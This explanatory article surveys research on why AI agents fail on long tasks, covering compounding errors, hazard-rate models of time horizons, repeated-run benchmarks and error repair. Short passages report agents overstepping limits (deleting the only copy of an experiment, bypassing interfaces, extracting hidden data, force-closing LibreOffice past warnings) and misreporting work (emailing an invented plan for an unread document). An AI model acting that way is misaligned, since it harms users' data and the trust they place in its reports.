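Suppose an agent carries out every step correctly with the same probability, p, whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the task. It gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through t steps with probability

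pᵗ

To find the longest task it can complete with a given chance of success, s, set pᵗ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the result is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. The table gives the number of steps for other values.

| Step accuracy | 50% chance of success | 80% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
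| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The formula can also estimate step accuracy from a completion rate. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0 when it could make only one tool call per step, and it completed 13.9% of the tasks. That corresponds to a step accuracy of about 0.994, or one error in about 160 steps. Completing half of the tasks would require a step accuracy of about 0.998, or one error in about 460 steps. Its error rate would therefore have to fall to roughly a third of its current level to reach 50% completion, and to roughly a ninth to reach 80%. These figures are rough because the calculation treats every task as 318 steps long and equally hard.

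### Why pessimists and optimists use the same formula

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula from assumptions like those in a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula gives pessimistic results if step accuracy stays fixed as tasks get longer. An agent with 99% step accuracy has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000.

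Sinha and colleagues instead hold the chance of success fixed and raise the step accuracy, p. When p is close to 1, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p, so the task length at 50% success is about 0.693 / (1 − p) steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles that length. For example, raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a short test, but it extends the 50% length from 69 steps to 138.

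To double the task length it can complete half the time from 64 steps to 128, then 256, then 512, an agent must raise its step accuracy from 98.92% to 99.46%, 99.73% and 99.86%. Each gain is about half the one before. Someone who looked only at step accuracy would think progress was stalling, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

The two readings are compatible. They differ on whether developers can keep halving the error rate, and the formula can't answer that question.

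A single error does not always ruin a computer agent's task, at least if an error means a step that achieves nothing. In OSWorld-Pro, 86.5% of Claude Opus 5's steps made progress, and a typical task took it around 65 steps, at 7.2 steps per subgoal. If every unproductive step had made the task fail, it would have finished fewer than one task in 10,000, but it finished about three-quarters of them. Most of its unproductive steps must have been harmless, or it repaired them.

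For an agent, then, p is better understood as the chance that a step leaves no lasting error in the result. This chance can't be measured from a single step, because whether an error lasts depends on what the agent does later. This is one reason scores on short tests are poor predictors of success on long tasks.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, and Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to test this. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first word was "alarm" (88) and the second was "coach" (−31), the total went from 88 to 57. Because the model was given the steps and all the information it needed, any errors came from execution.

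In one test, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer directly, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been the same on every turn, it would have been about 95.5%, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

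Models stayed almost perfectly accurate over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up each number. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from managing the state, which in this task is the running total.

Sinha and colleagues then considered two explanations for the falling accuracy. The growing history might make the task harder whatever it contains, or the models might do worse because the history contained their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

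Even when every earlier answer was correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Larger models overcame only the first effect. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still made more errors after a history full of errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow mistakes with more mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it.

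### What reasoning changes

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the record may have helped, because each turn then started fresh. Showing ordinary models only their last few turns also reduced the effect, but this works only because the running sum depends on nothing older than the latest total.

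Today's leading agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning may affect them much less than it did the models in these tests. But the reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and an agent filing an expense claim can't ignore its earlier work as easily, because any wrong amount it typed is still in the form. Anthropic's newest models also keep their earlier reasoning in the record, so they may lack the Qwen3 models' protection if it came from clearing that reasoning away.

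Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120.

The compounding formula implies that GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. At those rates, the two models would have scored 99.9% and 98% on a list of ten words, which looks like a small difference, but 90% and 16% on a list of 1,000 words.

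All of these models have since been superseded, so the numbers are no longer a good measure of what good agents can do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites two related controlled experiments, one by Wanda Hou and colleagues on repetitive prediction tasks and one by Thomas Serval on keeping count over long runs. Neither repeats the running-sum test.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks. Using failed runs that other researchers had annotated, they counted those in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. By their estimate, something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on a simulated web shop and 48% on simulated household tasks.

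This is much weaker evidence than the altered histories. An agent may repeat a useless search because its record shows it did so before, or because it never had a better idea, and we can't tell which from the annotations. To separate the two, researchers could, for example, stop an expense run at step 200, correct the agent's mistakes in both the record and the form, and compare the rest of the run with an uncorrected copy.

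If the error rate does rise during a run, success falls faster than pᵗ, as in Guo and colleagues' formula for permutation puzzles.

### Agents with a half-life

The compounding formula counts an agent's steps, whereas METR's time horizons are measured by how long a task takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) connects the two by treating each minute of human work as a step with a constant chance of failure. This chance is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail.

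With a constant hazard rate, success declines like radioactivity. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, it completes a task that takes a person time t with probability

2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour half-life completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

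The account also predicts the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The agent with a one-hour half-life would therefore have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the S-shaped curve METR uses, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison. He argues that if the account is right, a long task probably consists of many parts that must all go well, and agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

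In METR's data, people's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of those of about twelve hours, where a constant hazard rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but his own rule that doubling the length squares the chance of success gives 0.4%, which strengthens his point.) The reason may be that people are better than agents at correcting mistakes. Ord also notes that the human results come from people of differing ability, and that a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce a curve of this shape even if each of them had a constant hazard rate.

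### Why 80% horizons are so short

METR's measured 50% and 80% horizons are mostly further apart than the half-life account predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. In Zhao's refit of METR's newer data, the ratio is a quarter or less for nine of the ten strongest models.

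Ord has since dropped the constant hazard rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

success = e^(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the overall timescale and k sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

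Under this curve, the 80% horizon is 0.322^(1/k) times the 50% horizon, or 0.15 times when k is 0.6. The model fails often near the start of a task, which shortens the 80% horizon, but fails less often per minute after that. Ord was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% one. That should have meant an unusually low k, but its k was much like that of the other models.

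A second explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that this alone could make the hazard rate seem to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on 45% of tasks, perhaps because they involve software it handles badly, and a half-life of 10 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 85 minutes and its 80% horizon about 8 minutes, a ratio of just under a tenth. The hazard rate is constant within every task, but the success curve flattens because the agent's successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind.

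If the hazard rate really falls during a task, an employer could watch the first part of a run and, if it goes well, monitor the rest less closely. If the rate only appears to fall because some tasks are harder for the agent than others, the employer should find out which ones the agent is bad at.

### What repeated runs reveal about the curve

Zhao proves that we can't tell from METR's curve which of these explanations is right. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates, so measuring the curve more accurately wouldn't help.

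If the hazard rate is constant within each task, though different between tasks, an agent that must succeed in both of two runs of a task faces as much risk as in one run of a similar task twice as long. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time should therefore be half the ordinary 50% horizon. For four runs, it should be a quarter.

The actual drop is smaller. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that requiring success in all four runs shortened METR's 50% horizons by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, not 4. Zhao also cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

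We would expect such strong agreement if the hazard rate rises during a task. An agent whose hazard rate rises steeply completes nearly every task shorter than some limit and fails nearly every longer one, so repeated runs give the same result. In METR's older data, Zhao's test rejected both a constant and a falling hazard rate for each of the five strongest models. He found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model in either dataset.

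That seems to support Sinha and colleagues over Ord's revised view, but Zhao does not claim that much. The data would look the same if difficulty for the agent grew faster than the time a task takes a person. His test also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of harder and easier tasks, for their length, as short ones do. In METR's newer data, the result disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, which he then checked.

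METR's tasks can't settle the matter because each comes in only one length. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping an expense claim after the first form page, after the third, and at submission.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. He slightly prefers the Weibull, but concludes that nobody really knows how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability. An employer would want to know this before letting an agent file expense claims without review.

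### The same everyday task three times

The largest published set of repeated runs comes from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four people from conflicting records. The typical task comes with 188 files, some of them outdated or irrelevant, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion. *ShellBench* tested twelve models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. Excluding one model in one harness, there were 53,100 runs.

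GPT-6 Astra, the best model, passed 62.5% of its runs. It passed at least one of three runs on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%. If every task were equally hard and every run independent, it would have passed at least one run on about 95% of tasks (1 − 0.375³) and all three on about 24% (0.625³). For several models, the table shows the actual rate of passing all three runs and the rate expected under these assumptions.

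| Model | Runs passed | All three passed | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 0.7% |

Astra's failures concentrate in particular tasks. It passed all three attempts on about 49% of tasks, failed all three on 25%, and had mixed results on the remaining 26%. Based on these shares, its next attempt at the same task succeeded about 86% of the time after a success and about 23% of the time after a failure. Rerunning a failed task is therefore unlikely to help, even if the user can recognise a good result.

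A benchmark's total score doesn't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. Across repeated rounds of attempts, the standard deviation of Astra's score in each harness was at most 2.5 points, but a quarter of the tasks switched between pass and fail.

The stronger models were also more consistent. The share of tasks that Astra passed three times was 78% of its single-run score, compared with 45% for GPT-6 Luna. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that passes nearly every task in a single run must also pass most of them three times.

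Failures concentrated in certain tasks are consistent with the compounding formula, under which longer tasks fail more often. But occasional random slips across equally hard tasks can't explain them. Many of the errors must be ones the agent tends to repeat whenever it handles the same material. StateAct's final check showed the same tendency, approving most of the imperfect results it was given.

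### How the grading affects consistency

Some of the repeated failures in ShellBench are less serious than they seem. In the restaurant task, the user explicitly asks for a short note that names the files behind the decision. Out of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information, Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

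Other repeated failures would cost the user more. In a task about freight charges, 40% of the attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

The judge also adds some inconsistency. Koc and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the models in the test, grade 90 of the 100 tasks. When it repeatedly graded 40 unchanged results, six received both a pass and a fail. Some of the mixed results in the main test must therefore come from the judge, so the agents' work is probably more consistent than their scores.

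The judge also seems too strict. Human graders agreed with 186 of the 198 passes they checked, but only 64 of the 80 fails. A run has to meet all of a task's criteria, typically seven or eight, so grading errors compound just as errors in the work do, and one mistaken fail is enough to fail a good run.

The test is limited as evidence about long tasks in two ways. Its runs are short, with a median of one to three minutes depending on the harness, so they contain far fewer steps than an OSWorld 2.0 task. The three attempts also start from exactly the same files, whereas an employee's next expense claim will have new receipts. An agent that got this month's claim right three times out of three could still fail on next month's.

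### Reliability as more than a success rate

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four dimensions from fields such as safety-critical engineering:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions;
- robustness: whether it copes when conditions change, or fails abruptly;
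- predictability: whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail;
- safety: how bad the consequences are when it does fail.

According to the paper, a more capable agent isn't automatically more reliable, and ShellBench results support this on some dimensions of reliability. Changing the harness is one test of robustness. With the same tasks and files, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of its runs in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code. The share of tasks it passed all three times fell from 50% to 35%. Claude Fable 5.2's share of runs passed fell much less, from 65.3% to 63.0%, although the two models have almost the same average over all five harnesses.

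Safety didn't follow ability closely either. Koc and colleagues marked about half of their criteria as safety criteria, such as not revealing a private calendar entry in a reply to a clinic. Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass rate only four points below Astra's, but it failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs, compared with 9.4% for Astra. Part of the gap comes from runs in which Gemini left no files and so failed every criterion. Without such runs, the figures are 15.8% and 9.1%. An answer also fails many of the safety criteria if it merely doesn't mention the danger, so a failure doesn't always mean the agent did something harmful.

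Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion. An agent could fail in this way by entering every amount on an expense claim correctly but attaching a bank statement that shows the employee's private purchases.

ShellBench doesn't test predictability, but its results show how useful it would be. Astra got about half of the tasks right every time. If it could predict which new tasks it would reliably get right, a user could leave those to it and do the rest themselves. Without such predictions, the user has to check all of its work, including the tasks it reliably gets right.

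## Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent doesn't need perfect steps to finish a long task if it can repair its errors before it hands in the work. The compounding formula, pᵗ, is easy to extend to cover this. Suppose the agent catches and repairs each error with probability r. A step then leaves a lasting error only if the agent makes a mistake (probability 1 − p) and fails to repair it (probability 1 − r). The chance of getting through t steps with no lasting error is

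[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ᵗ

Repair therefore multiplies the task length at 50% success by about 1 / (1 − r). The table assumes 99% step accuracy and includes the 493 steps of the expense run.

| Share of errors repaired | Length at 50% success | Chance of completing 493 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 steps | 0.7% |
| 50% | 138 steps | 8% |
| 80% | 346 steps | 37% |
| 90% | 693 steps | 61% |
| 99% | 6,931 steps | 95% |

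An agent that repairs nine errors in ten gets as far as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Repairs also take steps, but only a fairly small share of the total. If each repair means redoing 17 steps, about 590 of the 693 steps in the table are useful work.

The formula treats all errors as equally easy to catch, so it overestimates how much repair helps. If an agent misreads a certain kind of receipt every time it looks, checking again won't help. If a fifth of its errors are of this kind, r can't exceed 80%, and repair can make the feasible task at most five times longer.

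### Detecting, diagnosing and undoing

The agent that read 05/06/2026 as 5 June entered $684 for the conference registration. It detects the error if it sees that there is no $684 bank charge and treats this as a sign that its figure is wrong. It finds the root cause if it traces the figure back to the date. To undo the effects, it has to correct the amount, delete its note that the employee paid with another card, and attach the proof of payment.

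A repair needs all three steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time repairs only 51% of its errors. Even that repair rate doubles the length of the tasks it can handle.

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In a run that Hu and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, and instead sent an invented work plan and deadline.

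### Taking over after an agent's own error

Many tests of repair use artificial errors, such as a deliberately wrong click. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) instead presents 1,216 test cases based on mistakes that agents made themselves in mostly short graphical tasks. CUA-Recovery, which Hu and colleagues released in October 2026, does the same for long tasks.

Hu and colleagues joined tasks on a simulated office worker's computer with 17 applications, so that the result of one task became an input to the next. A program carried out each joined task to obtain the correct value at every stage. Six agents attempted the tasks. By comparing each failed run with the correct values, they located its root cause, which is the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have succeeded. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so that each test case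 contains exactly one error.

Each test case was a failed run, replayed and stopped 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. The test cases covered 2,250 states from 100 tasks. The agent that had made the error then took over, with the old record as its own history. It was not told that anything was wrong and could take up to 100 more steps. A language model read the agent's first three pieces of reasoning and judged whether the agent had recognised a problem in the earlier work.

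The table gives each agent's lowest and highest results across the six stopping points. The last column shows how often the agent completed the original, shorter tasks from the beginning. As before, a task counts as completed if any of three tries succeeds.

| Agent | Test states | Errors noticed | Completed in any of three tries | Original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
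| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% | 5.1% |

Opus 4.8 noticed the largest share of errors, 44.0%, when it took control five steps after the root cause, but it completed none of those tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest completion rate, 25.5%, when it took control 20 steps after the root cause.

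These figures probably understate the agent's overall repair rate, r in the formula. Every test state contains an error that the agent had already failed to repair once, and the benchmark excludes the errors it caught during its original runs. Hu and colleagues also stopped each run at or before the point where the error became evident, so the agent often had to search for it.

The results for the strongest agents also rest on few cases. GPT-5.5 supplied 69 states, or about a dozen per stopping point, while the three weakest agents supplied 83% of the total. When the stopping point moved from 20 to 25 steps after the root cause, GPT-5.5 noticed more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that an error's consequences become easier to see just as the screenshot that would explain it drops out of the context. That is plausible,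 but the sample is small, the later stopping points also contain a different set of failures, and Opus 4.8's fall from 7.7% to zero could be a single case.

Noticing an error helped only modestly. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Only the gap between these rates is meaningful, because they evidently come from a more lenient grader than the table's. One agent passed 31.1% of the runs in which it noticed nothing, yet no agent in the table completed more than 25.5% in three tries. After noticing a problem, agents often left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

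Agents can recover from some errors without diagnosing them, which helps explain how agents unaware of their mistakes still succeeded. In 12.7% of the failed runs, the labelled root cause was running out of steps, and in another 10.8% it was stopping too early. An agent given 100 more steps may be able to carry on from where it stopped.

Planning and perception errors made up 57.3% of root causes, while execution errors, such as clicking the wrong button, made up only 19.1%. "Perception" here also covers misjudging how much of the work is done and repeating an action that has no effect. In one run, EvoCUA-32B counted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. In another, it waited 96 times for a command it had never managed to type.

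The errors became evident a median of 17 steps after the root cause. In 60% of cases, the evidence first appeared at the last step of the run, so the delay partly reflects when the agent stopped.

### What follows the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied whole runs, including successful ones, so its results come closer to an overall repair rate. The 2,518 runs included 1,851 tasks in a command-line terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run. To count as a mistake, a step had to change something, be wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and lead away from a solution. The agent counted as having recovered if it still solved the task.

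Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. If r, the share of mistakes that agents repair, were also 30.5%, repair would make the feasible task only 44% longer. The true r is somewhat higher, because an agent that repaired its first mistake could still fail through a later one. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. When it did, it had usually seen an error message about it. Agents caught only about one mistake in seven with nothing visibly broken.

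After a mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. In the software tasks, the agents' reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases, but failing tests often exposed it, and passing tests confirmed the fix. Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the feedback an agent gets and not on its harness. However, the mistakes in the software tasks may also have been easier to fix, and they describe their recovery results as directional. Their explanation suggests that agents will struggle to recover from mistakes in office work when they get no such feedback, as when an expense portal accepts a wrong amount without reporting an error.

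Errors also came in clusters. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Unrepaired errors could cause this by spoiling the steps that depend on them, although some clustering would also arise if certain tasks were harder than others. In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

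Rahman and colleagues then asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a finished run. The best found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Allowing a margin of three steps raised the best scores to 49% and 54%. Even people don't always agree on the exact step, and about 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

Telling whether a run had failed seemed easier, but the best judges did only slightly better than a judge that called every run a failure would have. On F1, a score that balances missed failures against false alarms, they reached 69.9% for software tasks and 88.2% for terminal tasks, compared with about 68% and 86% for calling every run a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failed software runs. GPT-5.5 caught 82%, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed.

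### Effort spent on checking and repair

In *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan and colleagues divided runs into windows of five steps and labelled what the agent was doing in each. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of every model's effort. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each, while Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Checking results took up 9.8% across the models.

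Yuan and colleagues expect large gains from more monitoring and repair. Agents spend a small share of their effort on these, but that isn't enough to support the prediction, because an agent that errs in 1% of its steps and needs three steps to fix each error should spend only about 3% of its effort on repair. MiniMax M3, one of the weakest models, spent a larger share than any other model.

The review of individual runs is better evidence. Agents often treated submitting the work as proof that it was finished, without checking the properties the task depended on. Some noticed a problem and didn't correct it, so more checking would not have helped them. In the purchase-order task, once agents had built an early decision into their plans, they often didn't fully correct it when later messages contradicted it.

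### Why models that reason still miss inherited errors

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 miss most inherited errors, even though reasoning models showed no self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test. These results are compatible because a model could do well in that test without repairing a wrong total, as long as it added correctly to it. An agent does the same when it accurately adds the flights and lodging to a wrong registration fee.

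Another possible reason is that models are bad at correcting text the conversation presents as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The 14 open models tested without extended reasoning corrected the error 64.5% less often, on average, when it appeared to be their own. With that drop, a model that fixed 80% of a user's errors would fix about 28% of its own.

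Tsui traces this to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%. Training data written by reasoning models contains many such words, so today's leading agents should have this problem less.

It also seems to explain only a small part of the failures in real work. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest.

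A simpler explanation that fits the agents better is that a wrong figure in a model's notes gives it no reason to reopen the receipt, however long it reasons about the next step.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that agents also don't use all of their ability to undo errors. The researchers took successful runs on short desktop tasks, had a model put the computer into a wrong state partway through, and let the agent continue. To test whether the agent had restored the earlier state, they replayed the rest of the original run and checked whether the task still succeeded. This reveals damage that a screenshot wouldn't show, such as a changed settings file.

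Agents that carried on without an explicit instruction to recover rarely restored the earlier state. With the instruction, success rose more than tenfold. But the instruction included a picture of the state to restore and a description of its hidden parts, so the agent no longer had to detect or diagnose the mistake. The result shows that agents can undo more than they normally do, but only when told what state to restore.

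### Returning to a saved state

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the computer's state that the agent can return to. To estimate how much checkpoints help, Bang and colleagues took tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and let it resume from a point before its error. Resuming worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had only one or two more attempts.

Even returning to a randomly chosen earlier step worked better than a full restart. This is encouraging because models often fail to find the exact step where a run went wrong. Going back too far means repeating some work, while not going back far enough leaves the error in place.

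An agent usually can't reset a live website, and restoring files doesn't recall an email it has sent. In one of the terminal runs, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the run still counted as solved. A checkpoint would have saved the experiment only if someone had made it before the deletion and stored it elsewhere, so the safest time to save or check is just before an action that can't be reversed.

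### Independent checkers

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, concludes that self-correction works on tasks with reliable outside feedback. When there are no tests to run, a second model can check the work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes running the check in a separate session, so that the model receives the work as outside material rather than as its own output.

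A checker needs to make different mistakes from the agent, and a fresh session isn't enough by itself to ensure that. StateAct's final check ran in a fresh session and still approved most of the imperfect results. If an agent repairs half of its errors and a checker catches half of the rest, r rises from 50% to 75% and the feasible length doubles. But if the checker misreads the same receipts as the agent, r stays at 50%.

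Training a checker on labelled mistakes might make it more independent. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout this way, and although it has only 4 billion parameters, it located the first mistake in a run better than much larger models did. When Scout chose the best of several runs of the same task, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single run by Opus 4.6 and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose.

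The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain over Opus 4.6 is about seven or eight tasks. Scout had also trained mostly on terminal runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, it reached 78.0%, just 1.2 points above the best single agent in the comparison. Choosing among finished runs also works only where failed attempts can be discarded, which isn't possible once an agent has submitted an expense claim.

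### Asking the user

When an agent can't resolve a doubt by using the computer, it can ask the user. On the six *OSWorld 2.0* tasks built around asking the user, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%. These scores cover all the work in each task, so they are weak evidence of how well either model asks questions.

Agents that got stuck often resorted to workarounds instead. In about a third of the 216 runs by these two models, the agent bypassed the interface meant for users, and in about 14% it extracted hidden data from an application. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice, an office program, and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. It should have asked whether anyone needed those documents.

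Asking the employee has the same weakness as the agent's own checks, because the agent must first suspect that something is wrong. An employer can avoid this by requiring approval at fixed points, such as before the agent submits a claim. The employee must then check the work, and she may also miss a wrong exchange rate.

### Training on real failures

Hu and colleagues also built a training set from failed runs, using 377 tasks that don't appear in the test. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, tried to finish each task from the erroneous state, with a hint identifying the step that had gone wrong. After eight failed attempts, the hint also included the evidence that contradicted the step, and after eight more, the records the step had affected. If every attempt failed, a stronger model got one try.

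The researchers kept the first attempt that passed an automatic check and removed the hint from it. The resulting 8,577 examples, which average 60 steps, show an agent that inherits an error, notices it and repairs it with no apparent prompting. They then trained the same small model on these examples and, as a control, trained another copy on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks.

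| Measure | Before training | Successful runs | Recovery runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited errors noticed | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Partial score after an inherited error | 5.0% | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| Completed after an inherited error | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Original office tasks completed | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |
| Web tasks completed | 24.1% | 28.4% | 34.9% |

The model learned to notice far more errors, but it still almost never completed a task when it took over after an error had been made. The larger practical gain came on tasks it started itself. The web tasks are a fairer test of that gain than the office tasks in the table, because the training tasks were built from those same office tasks. On the web tasks, training on recovery runs added 10.8 points, while training on successful runs added 4.3.

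The control makes it unlikely that extra practice alone explains the gain. Some of the gain might come from imitating a stronger model, because Hu and colleagues list 3,350 attempts by that model, which could have supplied up to 39% of the examples. The small model also started from a low level, so a leading model that has already practised on its own mistakes through reinforcement learning might gain much less.

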